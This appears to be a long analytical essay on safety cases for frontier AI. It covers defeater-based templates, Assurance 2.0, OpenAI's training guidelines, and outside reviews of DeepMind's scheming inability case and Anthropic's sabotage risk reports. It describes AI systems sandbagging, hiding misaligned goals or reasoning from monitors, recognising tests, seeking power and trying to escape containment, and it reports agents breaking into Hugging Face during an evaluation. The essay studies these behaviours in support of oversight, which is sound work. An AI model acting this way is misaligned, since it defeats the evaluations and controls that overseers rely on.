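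The researchers should also ask reviewers how confident they are in the system before and after the review. Reviewers who miss the fatal flaw and become more confident have been reassured without good reason, which is the harm that Rae and Alexander describe. If this happens more often with defeaters than with the plain checklist, the method could be dangerous even if it helps reviewers find more minor flaws.

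This design tests people who review a finished case, but eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 are mainly meant to help people write one. A companion trial could give teams the same system and test records, both already containing faults, and compare the cases they write. It would cost much more because each team would count as a single result.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. To check this, the researchers could include a real assessment that turned out to be wrong, such as the one for the 787's batteries, and change enough details that reviewers don't recognise it. People who don't sell any of the methods should run the trial and publish their analysis plan before it starts.

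## Defeaters in published frontier AI safety case templates

Many published safety arguments for frontier AI are templates, which show developers how to build a case without making one for a particular model. Other documents set rules for real decisions, such as whether to continue training a model. Both kinds can be compared by asking whether the writers name defeaters, tie each one to a claim, answer it and assess the doubt that remains, and whether anyone outside the developer takes part in challenging the argument.

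### The first templates

Clymer and colleagues' 2024 framework, which later templates build on, sorts safety arguments into four kinds, of which inability arguments are the simplest. In a control argument, safeguards stop the model from causing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause harm but reliably behaves well. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers it has reason to trust. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to need the later kinds as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that a third-party red team challenge the safety case by writing a risk case.

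By 2025, researchers had published safety case templates for several kinds of harm. Feakins and colleagues list one on scheming from Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation. They also list a sketch from the UK AI Security Institute based on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and an example case for safeguards against misuse. None of the listed work had gone through formal peer review, which they think is probably because the field moves so quickly.

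### Eight doubts about a cyber inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute wrote *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The template attaches eight numbered defeaters to an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It takes the term "defeater" from Bloomfield and colleagues' templates for autonomous systems.

The argument treats known and new kinds of attack separately. For known kinds, the developer lists scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer focuses on the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Testers then give the model "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has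 to find text hidden in a target system. The claim holds for this scenario if the model doesn't raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for new ones, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary.

| Claim in doubt | Defeater | Reply in the template |
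|---|---|---|
| The developer can deal with new kinds of attack | Harm may happen faster than monitors can respond | None |
| The developer can deal with new kinds of attack | Developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model | None |
| The developer has chosen the right scenarios | Some methods of attack are secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| The exercises represent the real task | Evaluators may choose exercises the model does badly on | Outside validation, or an agreed standard for tasks |
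| The exercises represent the real task | Combined scores may miss some of the model's ability | Outside validation, or an agreed standard for tasks |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Other people may keep their ways of improving models secret | Cautious limits on test scores |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Attackers may have better data for training the model further | Cautious limits on test scores |
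| The model did not sandbag | A sudden jump in ability may let a scheming model resist further training meant to reveal what it can do | Watch how ability grows across a family of models |

This is more specific than a general list of limitations because a reader can see which claim each doubt threatens. But the replies are short, and two of the doubts have none. Goemans and colleagues write that a full safety case should specify how the developer deals with them.

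Setting a cautious limit is probably the most useful reply, but it works only if the safety margin is large enough. Suppose an apprentice solves 40% of the exercises, the developer sets the limit at 20%, and the model scores 15%. If a tool later doubles the model's score to 30%, the model is over the limit but still below the apprentice. If a tool triples the score to 45%, the model outscores the apprentice and the argument is defeated. The template has no method for choosing the margin.

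A cautious limit also doesn't help against sandbagging, because a model that underperforms on purpose can stay below any limit. This is hard to see in the template because it uses one label, D8.2, both for the doubt that attackers may have better data than the testers and for the doubt that further training may fail to reveal an ability the model is hiding. The reply about limits addresses only the first doubt.

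In their template, Goemans and colleagues address two further doubts with assumptions rather than evidence. They assume that they have identified every relevant aspect of the exercises, and that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons why testers might underestimate a model. Both assumptions could be wrong.

Outsiders contribute evidence to the template, for example by validating the choice of exercises, reviewing test records or auditing the developer's quality management. These checks can expose serious faults, but none of them requires an outsider to argue against the case. Goemans and colleagues also do not assess the remaining doubt. They call for a more systematic approach to defeaters to establish which matter most.

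### How Barrett and colleagues find and resolve doubts

Barrett and colleagues offered such an approach in February 2025. They applied Assurance 2.0 to the part of the template about new kinds of attack, using invented details and numbers. Their seven-day response plan gives the company one day to detect an attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline.

They recommend starting with a team drawn from different professions, which for this case would include experts in cybersecurity, safety engineering and frontier AI. The search for doubts then has three rounds:

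- **Inside the team:** Members hold regular sessions in which they attack their own argument. They can use language models, checklists, and "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the case has failed and ask why.
- **Inside the company:** Experts who did not help to build the case look for more doubts.
- **Outside the company:** Evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers do the same.

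The team revises the case after each round so that later critics don't spend time on faults already found. Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, where the biases of the two sides should largely cancel out. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite one striking example, an external review that found a missile defence system could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

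The checklist for cyber inability arguments includes some useful questions, such as whether "uplift" has a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than lower down. If the meanings differ, a developer could show that a model gives no help of one kind and conclude that it gives no help of another. It also includes a warning against choosing an unusually difficult exercise, which would make the model look safer. Other entries, such as "unknown unknowns", give a reviewer little to investigate.

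Barrett and colleagues suggest a change to the system for each of the two doubts about this plan. To address slow detection, the company could reduce the model's ability to cause new kinds of attack and then collect new evidence. To address the risk that managers ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure, it could give an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions. The second change is especially good because it deals with the managers' incentives, which another successful test of the procedure would not change.

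Accepting one of these doubts as residual is harder. Assurance 2.0 requires the team to estimate the risk first, but Barrett and colleagues found no method in the framework for doing so. They also ran into a circular problem in this example. The company relies on monitoring because it can't predict new kinds of attack, but it can't estimate the risk of missing an attack without some idea of what the attack would be. They suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage from a surprise. A developer that did this would still need to show that its resilience was sufficient.

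### Which doubt to investigate first

Assurance 2.0 requires the team to deal with every doubt but does not specify the order. The order matters because finding a problem early can prevent wasted work and, after release, reduce how long people are exposed to a danger.

Barrett and colleagues put doubts about reasoning steps first, because a fault there can make the evidence underneath irrelevant. Next come doubts that would force large changes to the system or the argument. They rank the rest with a score:

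$$\text{score} = \frac{w_P P + w_I I}{w_E E}$$

*P* is the probability that the team will sustain the doubt, and *I* is how much refuting the doubt would raise confidence in the top claim. *E* is the effort of investigating the doubt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team chooses the weights *w*, which are all 1 in the example.

| | Slow detection | Failure to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of sustaining the doubt | 0.75 | 0.65 |
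| Gain in confidence if refuted | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team would therefore investigate slow detection first. But by Barrett and colleagues' own first rule, the shutdown doubt should probably have been put first before the scoring stage. They say that neither doubt affects a reasoning step, although earlier in the paper they attach the shutdown doubt to the step from a successful shutdown test to the claim that the company will really shut the model down.

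Another weakness of the formula is that it adds probability to impact. Suppose one doubt has an 80% chance of being right but an impact of only 0.01, and another has a 30% chance and an impact of 0.4. If each takes an effort of 0.5, the trivial doubt scores 1.62 and the serious one 1.40. Multiplying probability by impact, then dividing by effort, would give the serious doubt a score 15 times higher. Barrett and colleagues notice that their impact figures are about a tenth the size of their probabilities. They advise teams to try different weights, but only carefully chosen weights would correct the problem.

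The method also assumes that doubts are independent, but one test might settle two of them, or a change that resolves one might make another irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues leave dependence between doubts for later work. Their first two rules are a sensible way to plan an investigation even without the formula.

### Where the probabilities come from

A team needs probability estimates to use this score or to calculate confidence in the whole case. Barrett and colleagues tried getting them from a language model. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and assigned them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates until they roughly agreed, for up to five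 rounds.

Barrett and colleagues checked the method by giving the panel 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. They then asked it about the eight defeaters in the cyber template. Its average estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them and 19% for the eighth, that a scheming model could resist further training.

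The results varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points between runs, which Barrett and colleagues see as a benefit because another team could reproduce the estimates. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. The method also gives more weight to copies that change their answers least, even though a copy can be consistently wrong. Good calibration on public events also doesn't show that the panel can judge a doubt about a particular company's tests. Because the seven estimates are similar, they would hardly help a team decide which doubt to investigate first.

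A newer model might make better estimates, but the confidence calculation would still be demanding. The seven-day argument has seven components, made up of three judgements about evidence and four side claims. If all seven must be true and are independent, and the team has the same confidence *p* in each, then 95% confidence in the whole argument requires:

$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.993$$

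The team therefore needs 99.3% confidence in each component, including the claim that managers will shut down a profitable model on time. The sum-of-doubts rule gives almost the same figure. This argument is also only a fragment of a safety case, and an argument with 70 such components would need about 99.93% confidence in each.

Bloomfield and Rushby's newer calculation method wouldn't help here, because the company has to complete all three stages. Barrett and colleagues agree with them that the numbers are mainly useful for comparing versions of an argument. Many practitioners are sceptical even of that use. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

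They also consider how to present the result to executives, who may have little technical background. They propose a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, agreement among experts, and numerical confidence. In their example, numerical confidence is low, and they expect that a decision-maker who saw this would ask why. Separate ratings are useful here because a single overall grade could hide the low confidence.

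### Documents that companies use for real decisions

Companies have published less about how they record doubts when they decide whether to train or release a model. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commitment from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. Anthropic commits to developing an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals, which has to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The quoted wording requires a positive argument but doesn't require anyone to search it for defeaters.

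The comparison also lists who reviews such decisions. Anthropic's decisions can go to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind's to internal safety councils, and OpenAI's to a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. These bodies can ask hard questions, but each is part of the company it reviews or has formal ties to it.

Anthropic has also published risk reports, including reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed some of this work. A safety case is supposed to conclude that the system is safe, but a risk report can conclude that the risk is high, so its writer is under less pressure to reach a particular answer. The company still has an interest in a reassuring answer, so a risk report needs defeaters as much as a safety case does.

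OpenAI moved towards safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. After that, OpenAI could no longer realistically argue that its most capable models were unable to carry out cyberattacks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, proposes that the company produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

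卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, that the documents must cover three protections: training the model to behave well, containing it in an isolated environment, and monitoring it. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the first supports a trustworthiness argument and the other two support a control argument. Teams must also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues had thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of deliberately underperforming.

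The guidelines also require a dissent report, in which another staff member looks for gaps in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can stop the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all the affected runs.

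A dissent report could become a counter-case if its author develops the objections into a full argument. The independent risk estimate is especially useful because it gives the leaders a second figure to compare with the training team's. However, there is no mention of a requirement that the dissenter accept the training team's response, so a poor reply could still close a good objection. The dissenter also works for the company and has no veto. Those with a veto share responsibility for the company's progress, although it helps that any one of them can stop a run.

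OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when they appeared. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their containment, which is a direct way to look for a rebutting defeater. Failed attempts are weaker evidence than a successful escape, since the models might not have tried their hardest.

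OpenAI has since proposed that other developers accept similar checks. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the thresholds lie or what counts as passing, so critics can't yet know what a developer would have to prove.

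### Comparing the documents

The table applies the five questions to four documents. The third is an example argument by Feakins and colleagues, who criticise the AI templates. They built it to show how safety engineers would construct one.

| Document | Purpose | Names defeaters | Ties them to claims | Answers them | Assesses remaining doubt | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues, November 2024 | Template | Yes, eight | Yes | Briefly, and not all | No | Validate, review and audit |
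| Barrett and colleagues, February 2025 | Worked example | Yes | Yes | Suggest changes to the system | Try to, but find no reliable method | Search for defeaters in the last round |
| Feakins and colleagues, March 2026 | Example argument | No | No | No | Leave it to a named risk owner | None specified |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Guidelines for real training runs | Yes, in a dissent report | No rule reported | The training team must respond | The dissenter estimates the risk | Auditors can check the case |

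The two documents that handle individual doubts most precisely are about hypothetical models, while the only one in the table meant for real decisions imposes the strongest duty to respond to objections. A company could easily combine these strengths by requiring dissenters to attach each objection to a claim, so that readers could see which parts of the case depend on a disputed reply. OpenAI would also have to publish finished cases with their dissent reports for outsiders to judge the quality of the criticism.

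### The case for lighter documents

Developers have three fairly good reasons to avoid a full safety case in the style of Assurance 2.0. The first is speed. Barrett and colleagues expect the process to take significant work and see no obvious way to shorten it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow model releases.

The evidence is also immature. Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet produce a complete safety case for a frontier model, and they avoid a numerical limit on risk because it would suggest more precision than the tests can support. Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on collecting evidence makes sense for the same reason. A detailed diagram based on poor tests can look more convincing than a short report in which the developer admits how little it knows.

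A public list of unanswered doubts could help attackers. If a developer writes that its monitoring misses a certain kind of request, people who want to misuse the model learn which requests to send.

These reasons support shorter arguments, more modest conclusions and restricted access to some details, but they don't justify leaving out doubts that could change the decision. A developer in a hurry could list only those doubts, with the claim each one threatens, the reply, and the name of the person who accepted the reply. The developer could show auditors the sensitive entries, as OpenAI's guidelines seem to allow, and state in the public version that such entries exist.

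### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do more, mainly because they think a safety case should guide the whole life of a system. A developer would identify hazards and try to eliminate them, then make any that remained less likely or less harmful. The risk owner, who is responsible for the system, would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Feakins and colleagues think the templates' narrow focus on release has misled other researchers. Bowen and colleagues, for example, took the British military's requirements to mean that a developer needs only one convincing safety case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue until a system is retired. They also criticise a proposal to write a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, because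 decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

Some of their objections are about notation. They complain that Goemans and colleagues support the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. The criticism is fair, and Barrett and colleagues had already shown why it matters. Filling in the missing steps required them to claim that nothing would delay the company between the stages of its response, which a critic can easily question.

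Their own example argument covers development, release and later monitoring, so it is broader than the cyber template. But it contains no defeaters, and for notation they cite the 2011 version of the GSN standard, published ten years before the extension for drawing challenges. Readers can see what evidence supports each claim but not what the writers thought might be wrong with it. A safety case can therefore follow established engineering practice and still leave readers to look for doubts themselves.

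Their illustration of residual risk has a similar gap. A model may have learned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data. The developer trains it with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, then adds another method to catch requests that get through. The risk owner accepts that human feedback may make the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users, but this is only a side effect of the remedy. The doubt that matters most for the decision is whether the model would still help somebody build a weapon, and nobody in the illustration estimates how often it would.

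Feakins and colleagues recommend deciding how much risk to accept using the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the risk owner keeps reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They hope this will help with catastrophic risks, where even a tiny probability seems unacceptable because the possible harm appears infinite. But the developer must first put a finite value on the harm, and the principle doesn't specify what that value should be. If the harm were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate and the developer could never release anything.

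OpenAI's guidelines address part of the engineers' criticism because they apply during training, when the company can still change how it builds the model. For example, teams have to find and fix training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. A doubt raised then can lead to a better model, whereas the same doubt raised just before release is more likely to lead to a narrower claim or another safeguard.

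## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety arguments

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published safety arguments about particular models, and outsiders have reviewed them in detail. Those who reviewed DeepMind's argument worked mainly from public documents and found that it did not justify its conclusion. METR, which saw confidential material from Anthropic, agreed with the company that the risk was very low but disputed several of its reasons.

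### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company, because it lacked at least one of the two abilities it would need, stealth and situational awareness. They set the threshold for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, but the threshold for situational awareness at only a basic level.

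The claim about stealth relies on a comparison with employees. The argument is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. If DeepMind oversees its models at least as closely, a model would have to be as good at hiding as those employees. The safety argument divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing how developers train, deploy and oversee language models, using those facts to pursue a goal, and looking for new information about one's own situation.

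Nobody can safely test whether a model would sabotage a real company, so Phuong and colleagues used simpler tasks. Five tested stealth. One required the model to remove traces of its actions, and another required it to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor missed it. Phuong and colleagues compared the model's results with those of a few people. Another eleven tasks tested situational awareness, with the model working as an agent on a Linux computer. The researchers expected the safety argument to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months.

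They also listed defeaters, some of which concerned the comparison with employees. A model might be so good at coding that reviewers can't follow its work, might act faster than they can respond, or might have more opportunities to do harm than any employee. The company might oversee models less closely than people, because the models produce so much code or because oversight costs money. Other defeaters concerned the tests, which might be too hard or too specialised, have too few human results for comparison, or understate what the model can do.

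DeepMind expected the argument to hold in the near future despite these doubts, but it didn't estimate how much risk each doubt posed or explain why that risk was acceptable, both of which Assurance 2.0 requires.

### Twenty defeaters, half of them already known

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the review of this argument. Stephen Barrett, first author of the 2025 paper on doubts about new cyberattacks, led the review. Two of the six reviewers each took half of the argument, then criticised each other's work.

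They list 20 defeaters, crediting ten to DeepMind and presenting the other ten as new. Two of DeepMind's ten make the same point about sandbagging and weak elicitation, once for each set of tests. One of the new defeaters is that DeepMind chose the pass mark for the situational awareness tests arbitrarily, but DeepMind had itself called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

The new doubts are valuable mainly because five of them are about whether severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth. DeepMind had questioned its tests and its comparison with employees, but none of its ten doubts was about whether a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. A model may not need that awareness if the software around it supplies information that it would otherwise have to work out for itself. A model that is bad at hiding its actions might still cause harm openly if the people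 around it approved of them.

The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, but they also describe accidents that require neither. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, a colleague approves its faulty change, and the change causes a large outage. The reviewers also suggest limiting the top claim to scheming, which would exclude such accidents, but another safety case would then have to cover them.

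Limiting the claim would also depart from what DeepMind meant. After talking to Phuong, the reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. Much more of the argument therefore depends on this assumption than its place in the diagram suggests.

DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it. They offered two main counterexamples:

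- **CrowdStrike, 2024:** A faulty update from this security firm crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
- **Knight Capital, 2012:** A software error at this trading firm sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold at $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. By that definition, Knight Capital's loss was not severe. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were also both accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. They are still relevant, because if a careless change can get past ordinary controls, a deliberate change that looks the same probably can too. The CrowdStrike incident alone refutes the unqualified claim that people under ordinary oversight can't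 cause severe harm.

### How strongly the tests support the argument

The reviewers then asked how much more likely DeepMind's evidence would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They thought numbers would be too subjective and used five grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate confirmation |
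| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the situational awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| The model fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

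The claims that matter most to the decision have the lowest grades. Phuong and colleagues had reasonable evidence that the model did badly on their tasks, but much less evidence that it would do badly in a real company, where it may have tools, memory and weeks of accumulated information.

Most of the support for DeepMind's claim about stealth came from the two tasks on removing traces and evading a monitor. The reviewers thought two other tasks were weak evidence against the claim. In one, which tested influence over people's decisions, models swayed the decision 35% to 56% of the time without detection. But the reviewers add that this task measures persuasion more than stealth, so it doesn't show that the model is good at hiding.

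The situational awareness tasks had a different problem in that most of them tested the same thing. In nine of the eleven, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a job without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model with situational awareness would fail each distinct kind of test half the time, while a model without it would always fail. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8:

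$$2^{11} = 2048 \qquad 2^{3} = 8$$

Someone who started at 50% would end at 99.95% after eleven failures, but only at 89% after three.

A failure is also hard to interpret. The model may not have understood its situation, but it may also have been bad at using the tools, given up too early, or understood the situation and chosen not to act.

The two reviewers who did the grading said the exercise had forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but the grades were not directly useful. This is understandable, because a decision-maker can't tell from a grade of "weak confirmation" whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

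### The three counter-cases

The reviewers combined their main doubts into three counter-cases, which take the weak form and do not claim that severe harm will occur.

The first counter-case is about evaluations. It has six sub-arguments, and the reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough. Three criticize the tests: the situational awareness tasks overlap, the stealth evidence is weaker than it looks, and the tasks measure what the model does rather than what it understands. Another is that DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging. This is a particular problem for DeepMind's argument because a model needs some situational awareness to sandbag, and a model that has it may be able to hide it from the test. DeepMind can therefore fully trust a model's failure on the test only if it already knows that the model lacks situational awareness.

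The other two sub-arguments are more general. DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests of behaviour without explaining why this one kind of evidence was enough. The reviewers also argue that no amount of testing from the outside could be enough for a system that can cause severe harm, because safety engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the usual statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the target comes from the reviewers, not DeepMind. This sub-argument would also defeat any AI safety case that relied only on tests, so it is weaker as a criticism of DeepMind's tests.

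The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. The comparison between the model and employees is also doubtful because a model can work faster than people and produce more than they can read. Reviewers may be tired, hurried or too ready to trust a system that has been right before. DeepMind had listed several of these problems itself.

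The third counter-case is that tests of a product are never enough to justify releasing it. It identifies four further things that a developer must show:

- **Control of changes:** The version in use is the one that the developer tested, or the developer has checked every change since.
- **Sound testing equipment:** Somebody independent has verified the software that runs and scores the tests.
- **Governance:** Someone has the authority to stop a release when commercial pressure favours it.
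- **Competence and culture:** The people responsible are qualified, report problems freely and learn from incidents.

Aviation, nuclear power and medical device companies have to provide this kind of evidence. DeepMind may have some of it too, but the reviewers saw only what it had published. The third counter-case therefore shows a gap in the published argument, which DeepMind could partly fill by releasing or describing existing documents. The first counter-case would be much harder to answer this way, because DeepMind would probably need new tests.

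### How much the structured method added

The reviewers say Assurance 2.0 let them find important problems. But Robin Bloomfield, one of its inventors, helped design and write up the review, and the only comparison available is with the team's own first reading.

The members' combined notes from the first reading already contained many of the later findings, and it was already clear that the safety case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering noticed more. The members had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the first reading was not entirely independent of the method, but it still suggests that many of the findings came from expertise rather than the method.

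The structured review also lost some good points. When the team returned to its first notes at the end, it found four that it had not developed:

- The argument was about whether the model could scheme, not whether it was likely to.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model may have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind called this an inability argument, but its reliance on oversight made it look like a control argument.

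The last point turned out to be one of the most important when another team tried to reuse the safety case. Reviewers who follow a structured method can benefit from keeping their first notes and checking them before finishing, as this team did.

The review's verdict also depends on the purpose of DeepMind's paper. The reviewers judged it by the standards for deciding whether to deploy a model. DeepMind cited the paper in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the document that describes the model and its testing, which suggests the argument had some role in the deployment decision. But DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework, and the reviewers could not tell whether the paper was a deployment case or a piece of research. If it was research, many of the gaps are ordinary unfinished work. The reviewers praise the paper as unusually open about its structure and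 defeaters, and attribute its shortcomings to the state of the field.

The published review doesn't report any comments from DeepMind on the draft, so readers have only one side of the dispute. DeepMind may have answers, especially about the missing details of its oversight.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much better access to Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage its work or otherwise help to cause a later catastrophe. Its announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describes the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The following year, METR examined a similar report on a newer model in its *Review of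 the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| | Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential access | Full report, internal review, sample test data, written answers and staff interviews | Full report, draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Routes to catastrophe in the report | Nine | Eight |
| METR's view of the overall conclusion | Agrees that the risk is very low | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible |
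| Main disagreements | The model might hide bad motives without reasoning about them in writing, and might recognise tests | The model might recognise tests, and Anthropic has little evidence limiting what it can do |
| Effect of the review | Anthropic revised the report several times | METR dropped or downgraded some objections after private replies |

METR grades each objection by its likely effect on the conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change it, a significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, and a critical issue is likely to change the conclusion. An earlier draft of the 2025 review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version has 9 minor and 3 significant issues, and neither review has a critical issue. More issues changed between the draft and the published version than these totals show, because some of the published issues were new and Anthropic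 had settled others in conversation.

METR's questions about how Anthropic trained its model are the best example of what access can achieve. Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. But if they penalise the model for showing these signs, it may learn to leave them out without changing its behaviour. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model in this way. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

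An outsider with only the published report could have raised the same doubt but could not have discovered that the company's first answer was doubtful. The question was simple, and Anthropic's staff, like the engineers at BlackBerry QNX, found a problem when somebody asked them to look for evidence against something they had believed.

METR also challenged Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, since the company would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that such a model might want to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. This objection undercuts Anthropic's argument without showing that the model was pretending.

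The review of Opus 4.6 is more critical. Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR marked its view of this claim as "Uncertain". Anthropic's tests had missed a few minor kinds of bad behavior, so METR suspected there might be others. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's independent abilities was a small survey of its own employees.

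METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and says it would otherwise have been less confident. Public use is good evidence about a released model, but it isn't available to someone deciding whether to release one.

Some of the private replies improved METR's opinion of the report. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks in which the model learns from rewards, to see whether they encouraged the model to seek power. METR reduced a significant objection to a minor one after learning more about the results. The scan had failed for 4% of the environments, but Anthropic had done a basic human check of those. Anthropic also admitted that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than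 reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

These replies make the review more accurate but harder for the public to check. METR marks the objections that private replies settled, but the risk report doesn't include the information that settled them. METR also found that Anthropic had marked its redactions honestly and had mostly good reasons for them, though one redacted passage in the later report contained some information that could be public. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the 3 March version that METR had reviewed.

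METR's access had other limits. In 2025 it wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's official answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It couldn't verify the company's estimates of the computing power used in training. Because of a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also checked the review before publication. METR says the check was to protect confidential information and that Anthropic changed nothing. A developer that wanted to deceive METR might have succeeded, since the developer supplied much of the evidence.

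METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers another Anthropic report, on whether AI could automate AI research. METR again criticises survey evidence, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thinks Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

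METR reached a different verdict from DeepMind's reviewers partly because it answered a different question. METR asked whether the conclusion was true, using evidence from outside the report such as its own measurements of the models, whereas DeepMind's reviewers asked whether the published argument justified the conclusion. The reviews therefore don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more dangerous than Claude Opus 4.

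### A fictional robot company inherits the doubts

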